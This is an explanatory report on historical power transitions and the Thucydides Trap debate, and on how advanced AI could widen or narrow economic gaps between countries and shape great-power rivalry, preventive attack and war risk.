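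These cases also suggest why the fast shifts in the table were peaceful. The United States helped western Europe and Japan recover because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. Good relations may therefore have caused the rapid catching up, which would make fast shifts between rivals look safer than they are.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) popularized the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of overtaking. Of the 16 cases he found since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990.

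According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project tried to include every case since 1500. The researchers relied on leading histories to decide which states were rising or ruling, and counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of national power.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that Allison leaves his main terms undefined. Allison doesn't say how much the gap between two countries must narrow, or how quickly, for a case to count. New York University researchers who re-examined the project made the same complaint. They also thought the project should have measured how relations between the two countries changed, because war is only the last stage of a worsening rivalry.

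Hanania's second objection is that Allison chose countries that were already rivals. He compares this to watching the most aggressive people in a bar to predict how often any two strong people will fight. Allison's 16 cases omit Japan in the 1980s, for example, even though its economy was gaining on America's and many Americans were alarmed. If a rising country must make a military challenge to qualify, the list will leave out many peaceful rises.

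The project's website lists 14 more candidates, seven of which ended in war, and including them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, 12 or more wars in 16 cases would occur about 4 percent of the time, and 19 or more in 30 about 10 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but the Hapsburgs appear in three of Allison's first four cases, and the Second World War accounts for two of his 12 wars.

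Overtakings since 1950 have been much less likely to lead to war. Only one of the seven in the enlarged list did. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but Hanania points out that much else has changed, including wealth, the mass media, women's political influence and satellites that let governments see what their rivals are building.

Three contributors to a Texas National Security Review roundtable also dispute Allison's reading of particular cases. Allison agrees that 16 cases are too few to establish a law. But he has written in *The Atlantic* that, on the historical record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not", a conclusion that his list of cases cannot support.

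Levy, who is more cautious than some of the critics, agrees with Chan that overtaking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a great-power war, but adds that it could still make war much more likely. Chan also worries that leaders who believe in the Thucydides Trap will act in ways that make it real. Xi Jinping reportedly raised the idea with Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Enough About the ‘Thucydides Trap’ Already*.

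### Whether China is still catching up

At market exchange rates, China's total output rose from about 12 percent of America's in 2000 to a peak of about 75 percent in 2021. It then fell to about 64 percent in 2024, and the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecasts imply about 65 percent for 2026. Adjusted for purchasing power, China's output passed America's in the mid-2010s, and the same forecasts put it more than 30 percent ahead in 2026.

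The ratio of China's economy to America's has fallen since 2021 because of changes in prices and exchange rates. By official figures, China's economy grew faster than America's in every year from 2022 to 2025, which would have raised the ratio to about 80 percent if nothing else had changed. But American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices barely moved, and the yuan lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar. A government that uses market exchange rates may believe that China has peaked just below parity, while one that uses purchasing power may believe that China overtook the United States a decade ago.

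*China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (Brands and Beckley, 2021) argues that the United States should prepare for a major war because China's rise is ending. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) explains that years of rapid growth give a country the means to challenge others, and a long slowdown then gives it a motive to use them before its prospects get worse. This is the commitment problem, but here the follower is the state that expects to decline, so Japan in 1941 is a closer parallel than Organski's confident challenger.

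Beckley examined every fast-growing great power of the past 150 years that went through a long slowdown. None "mellowed out", he writes, and most repressed dissent at home and expanded abroad. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, he notes that China's growth rate fell by half in a decade and expects debt, ageing and foreign protectionism to lower it further. He and Brands calculate that China will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million older people between 2020 and 2035. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* quotes these figures but disputes the policy Beckley and Brands draw from them.

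Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to the possibility that China is levelling off, but questioned the comparison with the years before 1914 and 1941. The comparison with Germany is weak. By Maddison's figures, German output grew by about 3 percent a year from 1900 to 1913, only slightly slower than in the 1890s. German leaders feared that Russia would become stronger, not that their own economy was failing.

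Evan Medeiros, who advised President Obama on Asia, replied that there is little evidence Xi thinks China is peaking. In his view, Xi and many other Chinese leaders believe the United States is in terminal decline. This is a serious objection, because a leader who expects his rival to weaken has good reason to wait. Xi could change his mind, though, and outsiders might not learn of it in time.

Beckley picked his cases by growth rate instead of by rivalry, which avoids one of Allison's mistakes. But testing whether slowing powers are more dangerous than rising ones also requires comparing them with powers that were still growing fast. Japan, whose output nearly tripled between 1885 and 1899, fought China in 1894 and Russia in 1904. Later slowdowns are also hard to fit to the pattern. Japan did not try to expand by force when its growth collapsed after 1990. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan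 as its economy slowed, but ten years later it let its eastern European allies go without a fight.

China resembles Japan before 1941 in its dependence on foreign oil. It imports more than two thirds of its oil, mostly through seas that the American navy could close. But it gets most of its energy from its own coal, and it has been building oil reserves and replacing petrol cars with electric ones, which slows the growth of its dependence. A commentary from Tufts University points out that China and the United States depend on each other economically far more than most of Allison's pairs did, so they can hurt each other through trade instead of war. According to the commentary, China depends more on that trade, but its restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 disrupted American manufacturers within weeks.

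Giving way to a rising power, as Britain did, would be harder for the United States. Britain had few friends in the western hemisphere to abandon, apart from Canada, whereas the United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and giving way over Taiwan would make them doubt those promises. A concession near China's coast might also give China power as well as benefits, as the islands that Stalin demanded from Finland would have done for the Soviet Union.

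### Which conditions the cases separate

| Follower and leader | Follower overtook in total output | Exposed to leader's blockade | Allies | Nuclear weapons | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, to 1913 | Yes | No | No | Neither | No |
| Germany and Britain, to 1914 | Narrowly | Yes | No | Neither | Yes |
| Japan and United States, to 1941 | No | Yes | No | Neither | Yes |
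| Soviet Union and United States, 1950–1989 | No | No | No | Both | No |
| West Germany and Britain, 1950–1973 | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Britain | No |
| Japan and United States, 1950–1990 | No | Yes | Yes | United States | No |
| China and United States, 2026 | At purchasing power only | Partly | No | Both | No |

It is fairly clear that overtaking does not have to lead to war, since the United States and West Germany both overtook Britain peacefully, and that a country can attack without being near parity, as Japan did in 1941. Japan depended on imports during both of its periods of catching up but went to war only in the first, so dependence on imports is not enough to cause a war. Between the two periods, however, Japan had also lost a war, accepted American occupation and become a democracy.

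The effect of regime type is much harder to isolate. Both pairs of allies in the table were also pairs of democracies, and both grew rich under American nuclear protection. Alliance, democracy or nuclear protection could each have kept the peace alone. Britain and the United States had elected governments and no alliance before 1914, but they also had an ocean between them, a common language and a leading power willing to make concessions.

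Satisfaction with the international order is no easier to judge. West Germany and Japan accepted an order that made them rich, but they had little chance to reject it with American troops stationed there. The Soviet Union wanted a different order and still avoided war with the United States. Among these cases, this is the best evidence for nuclear deterrence, because neither an alliance nor similar governments restrained the two countries. But the Soviet Union also had plenty of its own raw materials and never came close to overtaking the American economy. China has a nuclear arsenal too, but it depends far more on imports than the Soviet Union did, and its economy is much larger relative to America's.

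## Whether advanced AI would narrow or widen the gaps between countries

Advanced AI could narrow one gap between countries while widening another. China might catch up with the United States while both pull further ahead of Nigeria and Peru. Alternatively, the United States might pull ahead of every other country, including China. Between the leading AI powers, the main uncertainty is whether a lead in the technology lasts. Other countries' positions depend more on what happens to the value of cheap labour, who can use AI well, and who owns it.

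Some researchers assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Others assume AI closer to present systems and predict much smaller effects. Forecasters' disagreements about who will gain from AI therefore often begin with how powerful they expect it to become.

### How a lead in AI could feed on itself

Rivals have usually caught up with the countries that first used a new technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the conditions under which AGI would be an exception. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, computing hardware and other capital.

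Gaps between countries in AI quality, AI use and income can widen one another. Firms use better AI for more jobs, and wider use gives developers data and experience that help them improve it. Both better AI and wider use raise income, and a richer country can buy more chips and data centres to run more AI. Other forces narrow the gaps, as rivals copy ideas, the leader runs out of easy places to use AI, and the follower builds its own data centres. If the widening forces are stronger, the lead grows until the follower can no longer restore competitive balance soon enough to matter. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, but adds that it would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

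The simplest version of the model has plenty of hardware and fast-moving investment. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the gap in how widely the two countries use AI, both in logarithms, so that zero means equality. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in *x* = *ax* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + *bz*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own, β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. Even if both gaps would shrink on their own (*a* and *b* are negative), they grow whenever βρ is greater than *ab*.

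Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if nothing added to it. The leader starts 22 percent ahead in both technology and use, which makes it about 1.5 times as rich per head. If β and ρ are both 0.1, its income lead falls to about 6 percent after 20 years. If they are both 0.3, it becomes about 19 times as rich per head over the same period. A moderate change in how much countries learn from using AI therefore determines whether the lead nearly disappears or becomes enormous.

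A shortage of hardware slows the leading country at first, because it cannot use more AI than its chips can run. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips, the shortage starts to help it, because the poorer follower cannot afford to match that spending. Slow investment delays the divergence between the two but does not prevent it, at least when hardware is plentiful.

In Sytsma's model, if *a* is positive, the technology gap grows on its own, even if the other feedbacks are weak. This could happen if the leader used its better AI to build even better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

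AI could also change which countries are large enough to rival the leader, which until now has depended heavily on population. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, so a country's effective workforce is its people plus its AI. In the earlier example, country B has four times A's 350 million people. If A ran the equivalent of 1.05 billion AI workers and B ran none, their effective workforces would be equal.

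### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on the version, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, and 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold gap in income per head within 20 years. If the two countries started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open that gap in 20 years.

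These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the values Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress feeds on itself by assumption in about five eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, were in that group. Another 80 reached it mainly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and only two purely because use and learning reinforced each other.

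With about 2,500 runs assuming self-reinforcing progress and 1,500 not, the published totals imply roughly this split:

| Outcome | All runs | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | 21% | 0% | 56% |
| Gap widens but stays below 100 to 1 | 28% | 22% | 38% |
| Gap reaches 100 to 1 within 20 years | 51% | 78% | 5% |

Under the model's other assumptions, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about 13 percent if self-reinforcing progress has a 10 percent chance of happening, and about 42 percent if it has a 50 percent chance.

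The middle row includes some very mild cases. Its runs ended with an average income gap of 1.3 to 1, smaller than the current gap between the United States and Japan after adjusting for purchasing power. A country could comfortably tolerate a gap of that size.

The upper limit of 0.50 is based on guesses. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed stays out of its rivals' reach. If only a tenth stayed out of reach, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and the share of runs assuming self-reinforcing progress would fall from 63 to 41 percent.

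The model also keeps every parameter fixed for 20 years, however rich the leader becomes. Sytsma accepts that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap would end up very large but finite in some runs where it now grows without limit. The model leaves out trade too, so a follower cannot buy cheap goods from the leader's automated factories.

In Sytsma's simulations, a follower could sometimes prevent the worst outcome by restricting the leader's chip supply and slowing its research after the leader had become five times as rich. A strong programme of such measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the extreme runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier roughly doubled the success rate in the self-reinforcing runs. But a follower would probably struggle to restrict a much richer country's chip supply unless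 it or its allies made something the leader needed.

### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, no country has kept a new AI capability to itself for long. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months.

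A seven-month lag matters more when the leader is moving faster. On Sytsma's assumptions about software progress, the quality of a leading country's technology now doubles about once a year, so a rival seven months behind has technology about two thirds as good. If the leader automated its research and moved four times as fast, the technology of a rival still seven months behind would be only a fifth as good. The rival could hold that ratio if it automated its own research seven months after the leader, but it would keep falling further behind if it couldn't automate.

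The steady lag since 2023 doesn't fit either of the model's main outcomes well. Chinese developers have caught up with each American advance, which suggests that knowledge spreads quickly, but by then American developers have usually made another. Sytsma assumes that the leader's head start fades after two years at most, whereas the United States seems to have kept renewing its lead.

Open-weight models also close only the technology gap. A government can download a model for free but still needs chips to run it, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. China may be better placed to use AI for physical work. Coefficient Giving points out that China already uses many robots to make cars, so it could readily add AI-powered ones. Sytsma gives every initial advantage to the same bloc, but if the United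 States led in models and chips while China led in automated factories, the two leads would partly offset each other.

CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* summarises a January 2026 report by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. The council argues that AI investment, performance and adoption are all advancing fastest in the United States. It expects AI to speed up divergence between countries and to benefit the United States most, though it describes the outcome as uncertain.

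### Why poorer countries could fall further behind

Many countries that caught up did so by selling labour-intensive goods, which low wages let them make cheaply. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI tends to reduce the need for both labour and natural resources, which are most of what poor countries sell. They also expected winner-takes-all markets to favour firms from developed countries.

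Services may suffer before manufacturing. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, many African countries hoped to skip manufacturing and move straight from farming to call centres, software and financial technology. Remote work for foreign companies pays two to four times as much as manufacturing, but AI can already do much of this work without robots. Service exports from India and the Philippines are at risk, according to Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*.

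Physical work is safer from automation for now because machines are expensive. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that replaces one worker costs 50,000 dollars a year. The worker costs 65,000 dollars in Seattle and 2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, so the robot saves money only in Seattle. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to become worth using in Lilongwe. Until then, workers in Malawi would keep their jobs, but the country would go without the extra output from automation.

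Poor countries also lack much of what makes AI productive. In his essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the Columbia University economist Daniel Björkegren stresses the shortage of people to use it. Skilled knowledge workers such as managers, technicians and professionals make up 41 percent of the workforce in high-income countries but less than 10 percent in low- and middle-income ones. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to existing jobs, and poorer countries have far fewer such jobs. Many clinics, schools and markets there also keep no digital records, so AI has less data to work with. In Uganda and Cambodia, almost all the gains from one widely used AI system appear to go to a small group of professionals.

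The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) similarly warns that low-income and lower-middle-income countries could gain less from AI because they have few knowledge-intensive services. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that catching up will depend less on access to AI than on the capacity to use new knowledge productively. They note that a technology can spread widely without making countries equally productive.

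Figures on AI use fit this account. Anthropic analysed more than two million conversations with its Claude models and found that rich countries were adopting AI much faster than poor ones, according to Ferra.ru's *Создатели Claude предупредили, что ИИ только усилит разрыв между богатыми и бедными* (2026). The gap showed no sign of shrinking. Microsoft's researchers found that adoption was nearly twice as fast in the global north as in the global south.

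Poorer countries may use less AI because fewer of their jobs suit it, rather than because they are slow to adopt it. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) compares Claude use per working-age person in 101 countries with how much of each country's work people could delegate to AI. The correlation is 0.86, so the mix of jobs accounts statistically for about three quarters of the variation in use. The researchers had expected middle-income countries to use AI less than their jobs would allow, but found no evidence of this. The gap between low-income and rich countries was smaller in AI use than in the share of work that could be delegated. However, Claude models also rated which jobs suited AI, so part of the correlation may be circular, and the data count conversations rather than finished work.

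If AI use depends mostly on the kinds of jobs people have, giving everyone a free account would do little to close the gap in use between rich and poor countries. The gap would close as poor countries gained more work that AI could help with, or as AI became useful for the work they already have.

### How AI could help poorer countries catch up

Skilled people are scarce in poor countries, and AI could supply some of their expertise. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, and about 90 percent of Kenyans settle disputes outside the formal justice system. Björkegren suggests AI that fully automates knowledge work might help such countries more than AI that assists existing experts, because a small manufacturer could ask for a whole marketing strategy instead of help with a spreadsheet. In rich countries, economists worried about jobs usually recommend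 almost the opposite, AI that assists workers without replacing them.

Experiments show that AI can help less experienced and less educated workers most. Social Europe describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall, but by about 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with over six months' experience who worked without it.

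In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem and let a random group use AI. The more educated participants did better in both groups, but the gap between them and the less educated was about three quarters smaller with AI.

Both studies compare individuals who had a computer, an internet connection and a well-defined task. A country's output also depends on roads, courts and power stations, and about 600 million Africans have no electricity. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), whether AI narrows the gaps depends on which constraints hold poor countries back. AI could help a great deal if the main constraint is a lack of expertise, but a chatbot won't do much if it is corruption or unreliable electricity.

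The World Bank, among the more hopeful institutions, describes AI in its *World Development Report 2026* as a lifeline that developing countries should grasp while they can. According to Down To Earth's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, the Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones. Generative AI could also make workers more productive in more than 16 percent of jobs in developing economies, compared with 18 percent in advanced ones. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, says that developing economies may no longer need "large models or big data centres" to benefit.

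The same figures can support a gloomier forecast. Workers are less likely to lose their jobs in countries where AI can automate fewer of them, but output there also rises less when AI does the work more cheaply. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* warns of a new era of rising inequality between countries. The two organisations disagree less than they seem to, because the Bank is mainly describing what poor countries could gain, while the UN agency is mainly comparing them with rich ones. The Bank also makes its optimism conditional on electricity, internet access, skills and working institutions.

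### Equal wages and unequal profits

Standard trade theory gives a reason to expect convergence. In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, countries export goods that use their most plentiful inputs, and trade brings wages for the same kind of worker closer together across countries. Rich countries are richer in this model because more of their workers are skilled. If AI replaces skilled work but not manual work, skilled labour becomes abundant everywhere and its wage falls. Manual workers earn more because their work complements the skilled work that AI has made cheap. Since most workers in poor countries are manual workers, average wages converge.

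But AI could equalize wages and still widen the gap between countries, because its profits go to its owners. Suppose the North has 100 people, 60 of them skilled, and the South has 400 people, 40 of them skilled. Skilled workers earn 5 and others earn 1. AI then brings everyone's wage to 2 and also yields profits of 1,000, of which 80 percent goes to Northerners. Average income rises from 3.4 to 10 in the North, but only from 1.4 to 2.5 in the South.

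| | North's income per head | South's income per head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| After AI, wages only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After AI, wages and profits | 10.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In this example, wages become equal and the South is much better off, but the income gap still widens. The South would have to own 44 percent of the profits to keep the income ratio at its starting level. The exact share depends on the invented figures, but poor countries now own very little of the AI industry.

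The profits may not last. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, and most of the gain goes to the people who use it. Open-weight models make this more likely, so they may help poor countries more by lowering prices than by giving them their own technology. The example also assumes that skills explain the whole income gap, but they probably explain about half. If AI makes skilled workers more valuable instead of replacing them, even wages would diverge.

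The economist Kenneth Rogoff's column *La clase baja permanente de la economía de la IA* (El Economista, 2026) also focuses on ownership. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have secured places in the AI supply chain, and Europe has a rare success in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Africa and Latin America have nothing comparable. A rich country whose workers lose their jobs to AI can tax the companies that profit. Rogoff worries that countries outside the supply chain will lose jobs without gaining any windfall to redistribute.

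In *AI meets trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) used a much more detailed trade model to estimate income gains from AI over the next decade in OECD and G20 economies. They found that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with it, but that a country needs to adopt AI widely to stay competitive, especially in the industries AI changes most. Their sample includes India and Indonesia but leaves out nearly all of the poorest countries.

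### Why the forecasts differ so much

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (2026), by the economists Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, simulates the effects of AI on the developing world. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the paper identifies two obstacles. Many countries lack the skills, institutions and equipment to use AI well, and rich countries may buy up most of the available AI services, which would raise the price for everyone else.

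*Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou*, a column in the Czech newspaper e15, reports that AI widens the income gap between rich and poor countries by at least 40 percent in half of the scenarios considered. Subsidising computing power for poor countries was very inefficient. The gap would widen even if rich countries gave away 5 percent of their total output every year. Only a faster spread of foreign knowledge, management practices and technology made much difference, which is close to what Imam and Temple would predict.

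The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the result comes from the model's assumptions. As e15 reports, he pointed out that in the model AI makes legal services in Africa dramatically cheaper but does nothing for farming. Agriculture employs more than half of workers in many of the poorest countries, so the assumption about farming matters a great deal. According to the column, AI already improves rainfall forecasts, manages irrigation and helps breed hardier crops.

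In his earlier essay, Björkegren wrote that if millions of data scientists set out to help smallholders, the returns would probably be small, because other things hold farming back. A farmer with an excellent forecast may still have no fertiliser, credit or road to market. Infobae notes that the Green Revolution, which raised harvests through improved seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, likewise did most for farmers who had suitable land, credit and transport. Still, assuming no gain at all seems too pessimistic, since a better forecast costs almost nothing to send to a phone.

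Coefficient Giving gets a much larger effect by assuming that AI's boost to growth reaches poorer countries late. In its model, an economy grows faster as machines take over a larger share of its tasks. Rich countries complete the change in 15 years and end up growing at about 18 percent a year. Developing countries follow ten years behind.

Ten years of growth at 18 percent multiplies income about fivefold, so by the end of the 25-year period, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Each year cut from the delay would be worth about 43 trillion dollars to them, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

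The ten-year delay is partly a historical estimate. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries, and found that new ones now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The internet reached poor countries about six years later than rich ones. However, the gap in how intensively countries use a technology after adopting it has widened. Even the smartphone, which is far cheaper than an automated factory, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

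The 18 percent growth rate is much more speculative. Coefficient Giving itself cites an IMF scenario of high AI adoption in which sub-Saharan Africa's total output rises by a cumulative 4 percent or so over ten years. That is less than a single year's growth in the final years of the other scenario. If the outcome is closer to the IMF scenario, AI would affect the gap much less than wars, debt or ordinary economic policy.

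The assumption about what robots can do matters more than any other. Coefficient Giving assumes that machines learn to do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction. It concedes that the implications for poorer countries would be very different if AI could do only cognitive work, because these countries could then specialise in physical goods and have many young workers to make them. The simple trade model describes this situation and predicts that wages converge. Poorer countries might therefore gain from a long period in which AI does cognitive work but robots remain limited, though they could lose that advantage once robots improved.

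### Growing richer while falling further behind

None of these forecasts requires poor countries to become poorer. If AI raised incomes by 50 percent in poor countries and 110 percent in rich ones, the ratio of rich to poor incomes would rise by 40 percent, which is in the middle of Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren's range. The e15 column argues that economists confuse inequality with poverty, and that cheaper medicines and larger harvests would be a huge gain however rich Americans became.

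The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* points out that nearly every country gained from the Industrial Revolution even as the gaps between them widened. According to World Bank figures that Infobae cites, income per head in economies such as Chad and Ethiopia was about 60 percent higher in 1990 than in 1870, but American incomes grew far more.

Still, some people could lose outright. A call-centre worker in Manila whose job disappears gains little from a cheaper diagnosis unless she finds other work. A country that loses its main export may have to pay for imports with something less valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz treat such losses as a serious danger. Relative income also affects what a country can buy when supply is limited. If rich countries bid up the price of computing power, AI services could become less affordable for a poor country even as its income rises.

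Coefficient Giving describes several possibilities for how long the gap would last after the initial surge. If growth stays high everywhere, the wider gap becomes permanent. If the surge fades, poorer countries keep growing quickly for a while after rich ones have slowed, and the extra gap closes. Poorer countries might also grow faster than rich ones while growth stays high everywhere, provided that growth comes mostly from ideas they can copy for free rather than from expensive machines. In the most extreme case, growth keeps accelerating and whoever is ahead at the start may never lose the lead, which is Sytsma's decisive economic advantage on a world scale.

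Advanced AI could help India catch up with richer countries or set it back. India is poor per head and earns a good deal from the office services that AI could replace first. But it also has many engineers, and Björkegren lists India and Brazil as countries that may have enough experts to supervise automated knowledge work. If AI ended India's catch-up, no third country would have an economy to rival those of the United States and China.

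## How AI-driven shifts in wealth could change rivalry and the world order

Advanced AI could put one country far ahead of all the others, keep the United States and China about level, or spread so widely that many countries use it equally well. Theories of war and cooperation disagree about which of these worlds would be safest. Most of these theories describe a world in which the balance of power has already settled, but the years before that could be the most dangerous.

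### Three possible worlds

| View | One country far ahead | Two countries level | Capability spreads widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Peace, since nobody can challenge the leader | Danger if one is overtaking and dissatisfied | Danger if a populous country overtakes the leader |
| Balance of power | Coercion that nobody can stop | Mutual restraint | More possible coalitions, but more miscalculation |
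| Commitment problem | Danger before the lead is secure | Peace while neither expects to fall behind | Peace unless one country is about to leap ahead |
| Prosperity | Peace among the countries that grow rich | Peace if both grow rich | Peace, after a risky middle period |
| Public goods | The leader can pay alone | The two must split the cost while watching each other's gains | A few large countries can pay together |

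Wohlforth's argument implies that a runaway lead by one country would bring peace among the large states, while Waltz would expect the leader to do as it liked. Both could be right. In Powell's example, if AI gives one country 95 percent of the power while it still has only half the benefits, the risk of war is about 25 percent, and that risk falls to zero once the country has 95 percent of the benefits too. A very unequal order may therefore be peaceful because the weaker countries have already given up nearly everything, probably under what they would call coercion.

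Two equally powerful countries may be less secure than balance-of-power theorists expect. During the Cold War, neither superpower could easily upset the nuclear balance within a few months. Two countries with equally good AI might lack that reassurance. If a short lead in AI could become permanent, each country could fear being helpless within a year, even if it could deter the other now.

If capability spreads widely, more coalitions can resist an aggressor, but some dangers depend on the least careful country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this problem, known as the "unilateralist's curse", to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with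 five developers and 64 percent with fifty. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

Safety research differs from restraint because one country can do it for everyone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since a Soviet accident would have been a problem for the United States too. A dominant country could pay for research on controlling AI by itself, but to get restraint it would need every other developer's consent, or enough power to impose restraint without it.

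### The speed of the passage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to reach superintelligence first. He thought it could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not attack first. Even if a world with one dominant country would be peaceful, rivals could still fight that country while it was becoming dominant.

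The risk that an AI-driven shift in power leads to war depends on how fast power moves compared with how fast governments negotiate. In the example of countries A and B, ordinary growth cut A's share of their combined output by only about 0.6 percentage points a year. If AI took one country from 50 to 90 percent of the power in two years, the shift would be 20 points a year. Under Powell's formula, a 20-point shift between one bargain and the next leads to war if fighting would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, but not if it would destroy a fifth. If governments could strike a new bargain every month, each shift would be less than two points, and they could keep the peace.

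In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that he and the other participants would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

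MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course faster. Problems arise because some things don't accelerate, such as human thought, elections and treaty ratification. AI advisers could help, and Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might monitor arms agreements or enable countries to make binding commitments. But those tools would have to be ready, and rivals would have to trust them, before the shift in power they were meant to manage.

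### Not knowing who is ahead

In an AI race, governments may also disagree about who is winning. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder for inspectors to count than planes and missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computer systems.

Suppose two countries each hold half of a prize worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If each believes it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 55 by fighting and 50 by keeping the peace. At least one is overestimating its chances, but neither knows which. Comparing estimates would help, but a government that revealed what its best AI could do might show its rival how to copy or counter it. Japan faced the same problem with Russia before they went to war in 1904.

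AI could easily create the kind of uncertainty about a rival's programme that Debs and Monteiro blame for preventive wars. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing weapons.

### The motive to strike first

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether states might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. A state that is behind in the race and attacks to deny its rival the advantage is responding to the familiar commitment problem.

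Suppose a lagging country thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping its rival's programme and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the country is sure its rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead, attacking makes sense only when being left behind would be at least a fifth as bad as nuclear war. If it thinks a decisive lead is only 25 percent likely, being left behind would have to be at least four fifths as bad.

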